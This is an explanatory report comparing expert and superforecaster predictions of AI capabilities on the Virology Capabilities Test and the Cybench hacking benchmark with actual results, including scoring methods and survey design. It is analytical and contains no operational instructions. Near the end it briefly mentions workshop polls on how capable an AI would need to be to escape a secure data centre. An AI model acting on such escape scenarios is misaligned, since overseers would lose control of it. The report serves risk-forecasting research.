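# Expert forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities and how they compared with events

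## What these forecasts predict and how they are scored

Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities are dates, scores or probabilities that researchers collect from people. They concern when AI models will be able to help someone cause serious harm, chiefly through biology or computer hacking, and what would follow. Since late 2024, forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving only after 2030, but a model had done so by April 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked what share of beginners would complete a set of laboratory tasks with AI's help. The median forecast was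 27%, and the actual figure was 5%.

Part of the explanation is that the two questions were about different things.

### Four things a forecast can be about

Test scores may be the easiest results to forecast, and they are the easiest to check. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A stated score on a benchmark is a convenient milestone because anyone can see whether a model has reached it. Two benchmarks come up very often in this subject.

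Virologists wrote the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about practical problems in virology experiments, such as why a procedure failed. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats a score as a measure of knowledge rather than of "end-to-end biological misuse capability".

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests hacking with 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. The fastest human team's time on each task ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The model runs commands on a computer and reads the results, and it gets credit for a task only if it retrieves a hidden string of characters called the "flag".

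A forecast can also concern a decision by an AI developer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out levels of risk and the conditions under which a model reaches them. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) asked people for the probability that OpenAI would rate a model "High" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats by the end of 2025. The rating depends on the model, but also on how OpenAI words its thresholds and how cautiously it applies them.

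Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance on a task that comes from access to an AI model. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model and comparing their results. If 5 people in 100 succeed without it and 15 in 100 succeed with it, the uplift is ten percentage points, or threefold. A forecaster may mean either figure, so it is worth checking which. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), who ran such a trial with beginners, point out that biology benchmarks do not cover hands-on skill or whether a beginner can get useful answers from a model over a long piece of work. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) of SecureBio, which helped develop the VCT, describe building tests that go beyond the question "does the model know biology".

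People ultimately care about harm in the world, which is, of the outcomes forecast, the furthest from a test score. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls capabilities "only indicators of risk, not measures of risk". A follow-up, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), breaks the yearly harm from one type of cyberattack into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To use invented figures, if 10 groups each make 4 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, the expected damage is $2 million a year. A more capable AI model might double the chance of success, attract more attackers, or do neither.

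A hypothetical example shows how much these targets can differ. A test has 100 written questions about growing cells, and specialists average 40 correct answers. A new model gets 90. Its developer reserves the high-risk label for models that clearly help people with only basic training, and the staff are not convinced that this one does, so the company announces nothing. A university then gives 50 students the model and another 50 only a search engine. Three students in each group succeed in growing cells. Most of the others contaminate their dishes, and those with the model don't think to ask it about the problem. Nobody tries to cause harm. Forecasters could be wrong about this model in opposite directions, by predicting too low a test score or too much success among the students.

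### How researchers collect forecasts

An elicited forecast is a number or date that a researcher obtains by asking someone a structured question. Researchers usually pick either domain experts, who know the subject, or superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions, but may know very little about the subject. For its virology study, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 superforecasters and 46 domain experts, most of them with doctorates, from places such as molecular biology laboratories and biosecurity think tanks. Binksmith and colleagues used 421 volunteers, whom Epoch AI, a research group that helped to analyse the results, describes as mostly junior AI professionals. Half of the volunteers expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so the sample was not neutral.

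It isn't clear whether to trust superforecasters or experts more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored a 2022 tournament with 169 participants and found that the two groups were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions with known outcomes, but that superforecasters were further off on AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over a later 18-month period. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less.

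Studies normally report the median forecast, with half of the answers above it and half below. If five people answer 2026, 2028, 2031, 2035 and 2100, the median is 2031, while the average is 2044 because of the one answer of 2100. Medians also tend to be more accurate than individual forecasts, since individual errors partly cancel. In the 2022 tournament, they were more accurate by roughly one standard deviation. But a median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. Parry and colleagues report a median probability of 0.3% for a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, but the middle half of their respondents gave answers from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

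Participants may also give their own range, such as one they are 80% sure contains the true value. If people judge their uncertainty well, about 80% of such ranges should contain the true value. In the survey by Binksmith and colleagues, Epoch AI found that 87.0% of the ranges did so for a software repair test, but only 57.7% did for AI companies' revenue. These percentages are a rough check at best, because all the ranges for a question are compared with the same single outcome.

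Someone then resolves each question by deciding what happened under rules set in advance, and these rules matter more than one might expect. Binksmith and colleagues tied their Cybench question to the 40 original tasks, in case anyone changed the benchmark. On the software test, they excluded the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for its o3 model, because it was the best of five attempts. VCT scores can also mislead, because many of the test's questions include images and some developers, as in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), run only the text questions, which make up a different, smaller test. A question about OpenAI's persuasion rating was never resolved, because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025.

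Forecasts of harm depend heavily on how the harm is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts surveyed in May and June 2026 thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by the same year at 2%.

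Where no outcome will settle the matter soon, researchers often turn to the Delphi method, which the RAND research institute developed in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual course:

1. Each expert reads the same briefing and, working alone, gives an estimate with written reasons.
2. A facilitator sends round an anonymous summary of the estimates, including the reasoning behind the outliers.
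3. The experts revise their numbers, and the process repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out.

Three rounds typically take three to four months. For their estimates of hacking risk, Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part in a modified version with two rounds. For every quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then met online to discuss one another's reasons before answering again. The discussion is meant to share evidence and clarify what the question means, not to reach consensus. In the earlier pilot, Murray and colleagues had to drop the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

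Human panels may not be the standard tool for much longer. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. It lists conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another has happened, among the remaining challenges. Many questions about AI and harm take this form.

### Dates and levels

Forecasters can predict the same progress with a date forecast, which estimates when AI will reach a given score, or a level forecast, which estimates what the score will be in a year.

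Suppose the best score today is 40% and the milestone is 90%. A forecaster who expects gains of 10 points a year will predict 50% for next year and put the milestone five years away. If the real pace is 25 points a year, next year's score will be 65% and the milestone will arrive in two years. The same mistake about pace causes a 15-point error in the score forecast and a three-year error in the date forecast, and the date error will probably get more attention.

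A date forecast that is too late can also be proven wrong sooner than one that is too early. If someone predicts 2031 and the milestone comes in 2026, the error is clear in 2026, but if the milestone comes in 2036, the error isn't clear until 2031 has passed. As of December 2026, any forecast of a date in the 2030s that has already failed must have been too late. A list of failures so far may therefore exaggerate how consistently forecasters predict dates that are too late.

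### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score for a forecast date is the number of years between it and the actual date. A forecast of 2031 for something that happens in 2026 is five years too late. This score doesn't reflect how sure the forecaster was. Two people who both named 2031 get the same score, even if one gave a 30% chance of arrival by 2026 and the other gave 1%.

Researchers commonly score probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

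A 30% forecast can be sound even when the event happens and the forecast scores 0.49, because events given a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. If ten events each get a 30% forecast and three happen, the average score is 0.21. Forecasting 0% for all ten would have averaged 0.30, and forecasting 70% would have averaged 0.37, so 30% was the right forecast even for the three events that happened. A single event that happens is still weak evidence in favour of a rival who said 60%, by a factor of two.

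Several surprises together are stronger evidence than one, but not as strong as multiplying their probabilities suggests. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to results that AI systems went on to achieve on four tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The 2.3% was for gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about one chance in 32,000, or about one in 500 using the domain experts' figures. But this assumes that the events are unrelated, and scores on different AI tests tend to rise together when models improve, so the four misses partly repeat the same evidence.

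The same rule makes forecasts of rare harms almost impossible to score. If no catastrophe has happened by 2030, a forecaster who gave it a 0.3% chance and another who gave it a 3% chance will both have Brier scores below 0.001, even though their estimates differed tenfold.

Percentage scores on a test have a different problem: points near the ends of the scale are harder to gain than points in the middle. Analysts can adjust for this by converting a score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). On that scale, a gain from 2% to 4% (0.71) is about as large as one from 10% to 19% (0.75). Suppose one forecaster expects 60% and the result is 80%, while another expects 75% and the result is 95%. Both forecasts are 20 points low, but in log-odds the misses are 0.98 and 1.85. The conversion works less well near the top of the scale. With 40 tasks, as in Cybench, going from 38 solved to 39 adds 0.72, so one faulty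 task can look like a large gain in ability, and a perfect score has no finite log-odds value.

### Errors about the present

Every forecast of AI progress depends on beliefs about what current models can do and how fast models will improve, and either belief can be wrong. An error about the present occurs when a forecast fails because the forecaster misjudged what existing models could already do.

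The survey by Binksmith and colleagues shows how a wrong starting score can distort a forecast. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%. They did not know while the survey was running that OpenAI's o1 model had scored 45% in an evaluation by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. A respondent who expected 25 points of progress would therefore have forecast 60% instead of 70%, and the ten-point difference would have come entirely from the wrong starting score, not from their view of future progress.

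Showing forecasters up-to-date results before they answer should fix errors about what models can already do, whereas an error about the future means they misjudged the pace of progress. The two kinds of error are often hard to tell apart afterwards. In the virology study, the researchers compared models with a top team of virologists only after collecting the forecasts, so participants did not have that comparison when they answered.

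Forecasters can also overestimate what current AI models can do. The people who forecast the beginners' trial expected the models of mid-2025 to help beginners with laboratory work more than they did. Those models already existed, so a mistaken view about the speed of future progress could not have caused the error.

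## The virology test that experts expected AI to pass after 2030

Between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 domain experts and 22 superforecasters what AI models would be able to do in biology and how dangerous this would be. It published their answers in July 2025 as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. One question asked when AI would reach a certain level on the VCT. The median respondent expected this to happen only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025.

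The forecast was clearly wrong, but it is less clear whether the experts underestimated future progress or the models already in use during the survey. Those models may have been close to passing the test, or even able to pass it.

### The participants and their forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited its experts from the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and staff of biosecurity think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and hands-on laboratory ("wet lab") biology, 11 in biosecurity only, and eight in laboratory biology only. About three-quarters therefore reported laboratory expertise, though not necessarily in virology. Almost half had studied a branch of biology, and about a quarter had studied medicine.

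None of this required much knowledge of AI, although the people from the workshops presumably had some. The superforecasters did not need any either.

A sample of 46 is small, and people who agree to answer a long survey about AI and biological weapons probably take the subject more seriously than most biologists do. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the institute's sampling as far less biased than that of an earlier survey, whose respondents had not finished their education and already worried about threats to human survival. Any remaining bias of this kind would make the result more surprising, because people interested in AI and biosecurity would probably notice AI progress sooner than other biologists, and the respondents still put the milestone years too late.

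Every participant first estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The institute then described thirteen capabilities AI might develop, and participants gave a new estimate for each, assuming AI had it. In the VCT scenario, the median expert's estimate rose fivefold.

In each scenario, participants had to imagine that someone ran the evaluation in the first quarter of 2026 and got the stated result. Most of them must have thought this very unlikely for the VCT, since they expected that result years later. When that quarter began, o3 had already been at the stated level for more than eight months.

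Respondents forecast dates in a separate exercise. The median respondent expected AI to outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT only after 2030. Most experts thought the capabilities in the study would probably arrive between 2030 and 2040. The superforecasters were not noticeably more accurate. The institute reports that both groups expected to wait until 2030 for capabilities that, in some cases, arrived within months.

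The median forecast was too late by at least five years and eight months if "after 2030" means from January 2031, which is the more natural reading, or by at least four years and eight months if it means from January 2030. AI passed the test no more than five months after the survey began.

This was the only one of the thirteen capabilities that the institute listed as definitely reached when it published the study. It listed one other as likely reached. The forecasts for the remaining eleven were still unresolved in July 2025. The VCT result is good evidence about the VCT forecast, but it doesn't prove that the participants' other forecasts were wrong.

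### The human scores that AI had to beat

SecureBio, the nonprofit that maintains the VCT, describes it as 322 questions on fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing the work and seldom write down. The test's topics include isolating viruses, altering their genes and growing tissue.

The format is stricter than ordinary multiple choice. A question might show a photograph of a stained sample that has come out blank and list five possible explanations. An answer is right only if it selects every correct explanation and no incorrect ones. Five explanations allow 32 selections, so random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

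Individual experts do not score highly on the test. The chart in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows an expert baseline of 21.6%. Virology is a broad field, and someone with PhD-level training who has spent ten years on one family of viruses may never have used the methods another family requires.

A team can do much better than a single virologist. Suppose that three virologists each know the answers to 20% of the questions, and that what each one knows is independent of what the others know. At least one will know the answer to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions. A real team would score less than 49% because it won't always recognise which member is right, but it could still easily beat any of its members. The score to beat is higher still when it comes from the best of five such teams.

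The institute and SecureBio made the comparison together. They used the best score among five teams of virologists as the threshold, and o3 matched it.

"Matched" is slightly weaker than the milestone, which was that AI would outperform the top team, so a strict judge might have waited for a clear win. According to the study's abstract, however, AI models had crossed the threshold. Even on the strict reading, AI had passed the milestone by April 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any model SecureBio had tested before, including o3. That was almost four years before 2030.

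The institute had less evidence for the other capability that it thought AI had probably reached, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats. A test of this kind is harder to resolve than the VCT because someone has to grade written answers and decide what counts as "strong". SecureBio grades the 96 open-ended questions in another of its tests, World Class Bio, against lists of points that an answer must and must not contain, but two careful graders could still draw up different lists. "Likely" seems a fair description of the evidence, and this case should count for less than the VCT in a tally of capabilities that arrived earlier than experts expected.

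### Beating one virologist and beating a team

Accounts of the VCT often conflate two comparisons, AI against individual experts and AI against a team of experts. The forecasters had answered a question about a team, but TIME reported that AI could outperform PhD-level virologists and said this was "the very thing" that forecasters had warned about. Teran mentions only the individual comparison in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, a March 2026 review of AI and biology, which says that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperform human experts in the experts' own areas.

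AI reached the level of a typical individual first. A speaker in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o had matched the median virologist within their own narrow area of expertise. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, well before the survey.

Oddly, AI matched the top team on the VCT before it could beat every individual expert. OpenAI's o3 matched the team a year before GPT-5.5 became the company's first model to outscore all the individual experts who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so earlier.

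This is probably because individual experts often answered only some of the questions, and shorter tests produce more extreme scores. A virologist who gets 40% of such questions right in the long run has about a one-in-six chance of getting at least six out of ten, and with enough virologists, one or two will score unusually high by chance. In an extreme case, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on SecureBio's World Class Bio test except one, who had answered only two questions.

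How hard it is to do "better than every expert" therefore depends on how many experts took the test and how many questions each answered. The best team score out of five is a stable enough standard to resolve a forecast, as long as nobody substitutes individual experts' scores for it.

### Had a model already passed during the survey?

The institute's heading for the result, "Experts are underestimating current LLM capabilities", describes an error about the present. TIME instead describes an error in predicting the future, writing that the forecasters showed a lack of understanding of the rate of AI progress.

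If a model available between December 2024 and February 2025 could match the top team, the institute is right and the respondents' error was entirely about what AI could do at the time. They would have predicted a date in the 2030s for something that had already happened.

The evidence on this is inconclusive. SecureBio was testing models on the VCT while the survey was running, and TIME reports that the respondents did not know. But o3 is the only model the institute names as having matched the team, and OpenAI did not release it until April 2025. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so it existed in some form during the survey, although respondents could not have tried it. The firmest evidence about a model they could have tried is GPT-4o's result, which was at the level of a median individual and so presumably well below the top team's.

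So perhaps no available model had passed the test when the experts made their forecasts. Even then, most of their error could have come from underestimating what models could already do, and a rough calculation suggests that it did.

*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, a 2025 analysis of 27 models over three years, found that the top score on the text-only questions of the VCT rose more than fourfold, and that o3 ended up scoring twice as well as virology experts. The top score must therefore have started at no more than half the experts' level. It took about two years to rise from there to GPT-4o's parity with the median virologist, and then doubled again with o3.

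A forecaster who knew this in January 2025 and assumed the next doubling would also take two years would have expected AI to reach o3's level around mid-2026. That forecast would have been about a year too late, rather than five or more.

This estimate is rough. It mixes results from the text-only questions with a comparison that may have used the full test, and it treats a median expert and an average expert as the same. It also relies on hindsight, since SecureBio did not release its results until April 2025. But the conclusion would change only if the numbers were very wrong. Someone with an accurate picture of the models of 2024 had little reason to pick a date after 2030 unless they expected progress to slow sharply. Progress was also faster than the earlier trend, which accounts for the remaining year or so.

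### How well the result holds up

The respondents' errors are understandable. They were forecasting scores on a test whose results nobody had published, and many of them had probably never used the best models for virology. They also hadn't seen the 322 questions, so they had little basis for judging how GPT-4o would do on them.

This is a better excuse for the experts than for the forecast, because governments and companies ask the same sorts of experts for advice, usually under the same conditions. The study measured what such experts believed without being shown the latest results. Experts who didn't know how good current models were should also have allowed for the chance that the models were already very good. Some respondents may have done this, but the median date doesn't show it.

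The baseline also included only five teams. With more teams, the best score would probably have been higher, and o3 might not have matched it. As an invented example, suppose that teams of virologists average 40% on the test, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of five teams would then score about 46% on average, the best of 20 about 49%, and the best of 100 between 52% and 53%. Going from five teams to 100 would therefore raise the expected top score by less than 7 points.

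Models have since gained more than that. GPT-5.5's 52.0% dates from April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% in SecureBio's tests before its release in November. To beat AI in December 2026, a team would need to answer more than 61% of the questions correctly, nearly three times the individual baseline. Such a team may exist, particularly if someone picked its members to cover every topic in the test. But a better human baseline would most likely have delayed the milestone by a year or so, to a date still well before 2030. The forecast question also used the five-team baseline, so participants knew, or could have known, that AI would be compared with the best of five teams.

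Some of o3's score could have come from test-taking tricks, such as noticing that correct statements tend to be longer or more carefully qualified. SecureBio has since written VCT-v2, a version of the test that is more resistant to such shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. If it had relied heavily on shortcuts, its score should have dropped on VCT-v2. This suggests that the scores of 2026 models don't depend heavily on shortcuts, but it is somewhat weaker evidence about o3, a different model.

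The most serious doubt is whether the test shows how much AI would help someone in practice. It consists of written questions rather than laboratory work, and the median forecaster in the study by Parry and colleagues greatly overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a real laboratory. SecureBio itself considers it an open question how scores on its tests translate into real-world risk.

That is a good reason not to read the VCT result as proof that AI can make a beginner dangerous. The date forecast was still wrong, because the question was about the test. Some participants may have given a late date because they took "beats a team of virologists" to mean "can do what virologists do", which is a different and harder question.

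Three SecureBio biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also assessed GPT-5.5 outside the test format, spending about 22 hours in conversation with two versions of the model before its release. They found its scientific reasoning impressive. Given a set of samples and a research aim, one version proposed experiments that largely matched a study that had not yet been published. It also misread a published paper and kept defending the mistake until someone pointed it out. A beginner might lose weeks to an error like that, which an experienced virologist would probably catch.

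### VCT scores in late 2026

The results so far make a short timeline. The percentages are for the full test, including the questions with images.

| Date | Model | Result on the VCT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | Level with the median individual virologist | *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* |
| April 2025 | o3 | Level with the best of five teams | Forecasting Research Institute |
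| By April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Above every individual expert tested | SecureBio |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 52.0%, above every individual expert tested | SecureBio |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | About 61% | SecureBio |

GPT-6.2 Astra shares the top of SecureBio's chart with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It scored about three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but SecureBio does not see a distinct jump in biological ability between the two. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on a test about human pathogens but worse on tests of molecular biology and of very specialised knowledge. In log-odds, the gain from the individual expert baseline of 21.6% to GPT-5.5's 52.0% is 1.37, and the rise from there to 61% added another 0.37 in about seven months. Scores are still rising and could rise further, but how much further depends on how many of the remaining questions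 have answers that all virologists would accept.

The 61% excludes any questions the model refused to answer, and SecureBio tested a version with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. The score therefore measures the model's knowledge of virology, and a member of the public using the released version may get less information. GPT-5.5 had refused none of the VCT questions, so the two scores can be compared fairly.

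SecureBio now publishes its scores on a dashboard that covers nine companies and more than three years of models. A repeat of the institute's survey could show participants the current results before asking them to forecast a date, whereas the respondents in early 2025 had nothing comparable.

The highest performers on the VCT now include Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The company Reflection released Beam with open weights in November 2026, so anyone can download the model and run it. If Beam's score is anywhere near those of the leading closed models, Beam has probably also passed the level of the best virology team. Beam refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection's own tests, but Teran considers safeguards on open models unlikely to be robust enough to prevent misuse.

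## Forecasts of AI hacking ability

The best-documented forecast of AI's hacking ability came from people who follow AI. Their median forecast was that AI would solve 62% of the Cybench tasks by the end of 2025, but it solved 82%. Few of these forecasters are likely to be security specialists, whereas most forecasters in the virology study knew a lot about biology.

### The AI Digest survey

Binksmith and colleagues ran the survey for the website AI Digest between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They found most of their 421 respondents through X and the site's newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Nine in ten respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2040, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as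 bad as human extinction.

Anyone who came across the survey could answer it, and the organisers did not select respondents for their knowledge of hacking. Some respondents had strong forecasting credentials, including Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, who finished third. The survey is good evidence of what well-informed followers of AI believed, but it can't show whether professional hackers would have made better forecasts.

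The Cybench question received 345 answers. The starting score was 35%, or 14 of the 40 tasks. The median forecast was 62%, or about 25 tasks, and the final score was 82%, or about 33 tasks.

In log-odds, the starting score was ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62, respondents forecast ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49, and the outcome was ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.52. Respondents expected a gain of 1.11, and the actual gain was 2.14, nearly twice as much.

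The forecasters did not make the same mistake on every benchmark. The survey also covered OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast gain (log-odds) | Actual gain (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.11 | 2.14 |
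| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.53 | 2.10 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.79 | 1.24 |

Respondents underestimated progress on OSWorld less than on Cybench, and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the median forecast of 40% was almost exactly right. A general tendency to underestimate AI progress therefore can't explain the Cybench result. Of the three benchmarks in the table, respondents expected the smallest gain on Cybench, but it had the largest by a small margin.

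The OSWorld figures are the least reliable of the three because OSWorld's developers keep changing the test. They changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores partly measure different things.

Respondents were also somewhat overconfident in their Cybench forecasts. Of the 130 valid ranges they gave with 80% confidence, 70.0% contained the outcome, compared with 85.8% for OSWorld.

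### Whether the Cybench scores are comparable

A model usually scores higher if it can try each task several times. If a model has an independent 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the 35% came from single attempts and the 82% from ten, much of the apparent progress could have come from the extra attempts.

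The survey's rules required the AI to cost no more than paying a person to do the same work, and allowed it up to ten attempts. Human teams in hacking competitions can generally submit more than one answer too, according to *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, a betting-market page that reproduces the rules.

The starting score of 35%, from an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably took several attempts. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only 20% on the public leaderboard that TakeoverBench reproduces, which counts single attempts. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.9% with ten attempts, so it would be odd if the older model had reached 35% in one.

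It's less clear how many attempts produced the 82%. Epoch AI describes the scores as "unguided", which Zhang and colleagues define as the model getting no help with intermediate steps. An unguided score can still come from one attempt or ten. If the 82% came from single attempts, the comparison understates progress, because ten attempts would have given a higher final score. If it came from ten, the two scores are roughly comparable.

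A better check is to compare two models tested in the same way. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, the ten-attempt score rose from 35.9% to 76.5%, a log-odds gain of 1.76. The single-attempt score rose from 20% to 55%, a gain of 1.59. Both gains exceed the 1.11 that survey respondents expected by the end of the year.

The exact size of the forecast's error is somewhat uncertain because Anthropic left out three of the 40 tasks, which were hard to set up. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ten-attempt score was 76.5%. It would have been 71% if the model had failed all three tasks and 78% if it had solved them all. Even the lower score is above the forecast of 62%, which AI had already passed by September.

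### Why respondents expected too little

Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts and suggested two main causes. Many respondents stressed how hard the tasks were without extrapolating from earlier scores. Many also thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these might attract scrutiny.

Earlier Cybench scores would have been hard to project forward. Zhang and colleagues had reported a best score of 17.5% in August 2024. A score of 35% a few months later was twice that, but part of the increase probably came from extra attempts. On the public leaderboard, the best single-attempt score rose only from 18% for a model released in June 2024 to 23% for one released at the end of January 2025. A careful respondent who used only those single-attempt scores might have predicted even less progress than the median forecast.

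Other benchmarks were a better guide to Cybench. Some respondents argued that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise quickly because scores tend to climb steeply when a test is neither very hard for AI nor nearly solved. Cybench, at 35%, was at a similar stage. The same argument would have improved the Cybench forecast, although it led respondents to guess too high on SWE-bench Verified.

The expectation that developers would hide their scores was a mistake about companies rather than about AI. Because the question asked for the highest known score, a respondent could have expected rapid progress in hacking and still predicted a low number. Anthropic, however, published its results and presented them as useful for defending computers. It is impossible to tell from a single forecast how much of the error came from misjudging companies and how much from misjudging AI. It would have helped to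 ask separately whether developers would publish and what the score would be if they did.

The outdated starting score could also account for around two-fifths of the miss, measured in log-odds. If respondents had started from o1's 45% instead of 35% and expected the same gain of 1.11 in log-odds, the median forecast would have been about 71%. The rest of the miss would have remained even if respondents had known all the existing scores, so it reflects errors in predicting future progress or what companies would publish.

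Some other forecasters did better on the same question. Eight people on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a combined forecast of 70.3% in the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, though they may have answered later and with more information. Traders in the small betting market, which closed before the outcome was known, gave a 62% chance of a score of at least 75%.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its own staff also forecast Cybench results particularly well. The research group expects AI to advance very quickly, so its staff may have done well because they expected fast progress everywhere and it occurred on Cybench. Two of them were least accurate on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and another on SWE-bench Verified, in each case because they overestimated progress. Across the survey's benchmarks, Epoch AI found no significant difference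 in accuracy between people who expected machines to outdo all human workers by 2030 and those who expected this later.

### The AI 2027 security forecast

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, in April 2025. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projected the hacking ability of the leading American company's best internal model. Dean had also helped to organise the AI Digest survey, and the projection used the survey's 40 Cybench tasks and its limit of ten attempts.

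| | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench score | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Hacking horizon | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours |

Dean obtained the Cybench scores by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve in which log-odds rise at a steady rate. Going from 40% to 80% adds 1.79 to the log-odds. Adding another 1.79 gives 96%, or between 38 and 39 tasks, which is close enough to the forecast of 100%.

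The projection for December 2025 was very good, only two points below the 82% at which the AI Digest survey resolved. Dean had a few months' more information than the survey's respondents and was forecasting internal models, which Dean expected to be ahead of public ones. If companies did have stronger unreleased models in December 2025, the true figure was above 82% and the forecast was somewhat further off. It was still much closer to the actual pace of progress than the survey's median.

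The 100% forecast for December 2026 was too late. *Section 3*, a summary of the hacking chapter in Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that both that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on single attempts. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, again because of technical constraints, so neither result proves that a model could solve the whole set. But AI had more or less saturated the benchmark by April 2026, eight months before Dean's date.

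Dean introduced the hacking horizon to describe ability beyond what Cybench can measure. An AI with a horizon of 50 minutes can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a top team of five professionals 50 minutes, without costing more or taking longer than the team.

To link the horizon to Cybench, Dean took the fastest human team's time on the benchmark's hardest task, about 25 hours, and divided it by five. Dean did this because competition organisers choose problems they know to be solvable, whereas Dean assumed that a team on an ordinary hacking job might have to try about five equally slow approaches before one worked. A perfect Cybench score therefore corresponds to a horizon of 5 hours.

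The factor of five is a judgement, and the forecast depends heavily on it. With a factor of two, the same Cybench score would have given a horizon of 12.5 hours. To extend the horizon beyond a perfect score, Dean assumed that hacking ability would grow along with AI's ability to speed up AI research. The growth from 5 hours in December 2026 to 200,000 hours a year later is therefore a forecast about automated research rather than hacking.

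The supplement also drew on polls at AI security workshops, with 30 participants in November 2024 and ten in January 2025. The polls mostly concerned the theft of AI models and how capable an AI would have to be to escape from a secure data centre. They did not cover when AI would reach a given Cybench score or hacking horizon, so the accurate forecast of 80% is not evidence that security professionals expected that result.

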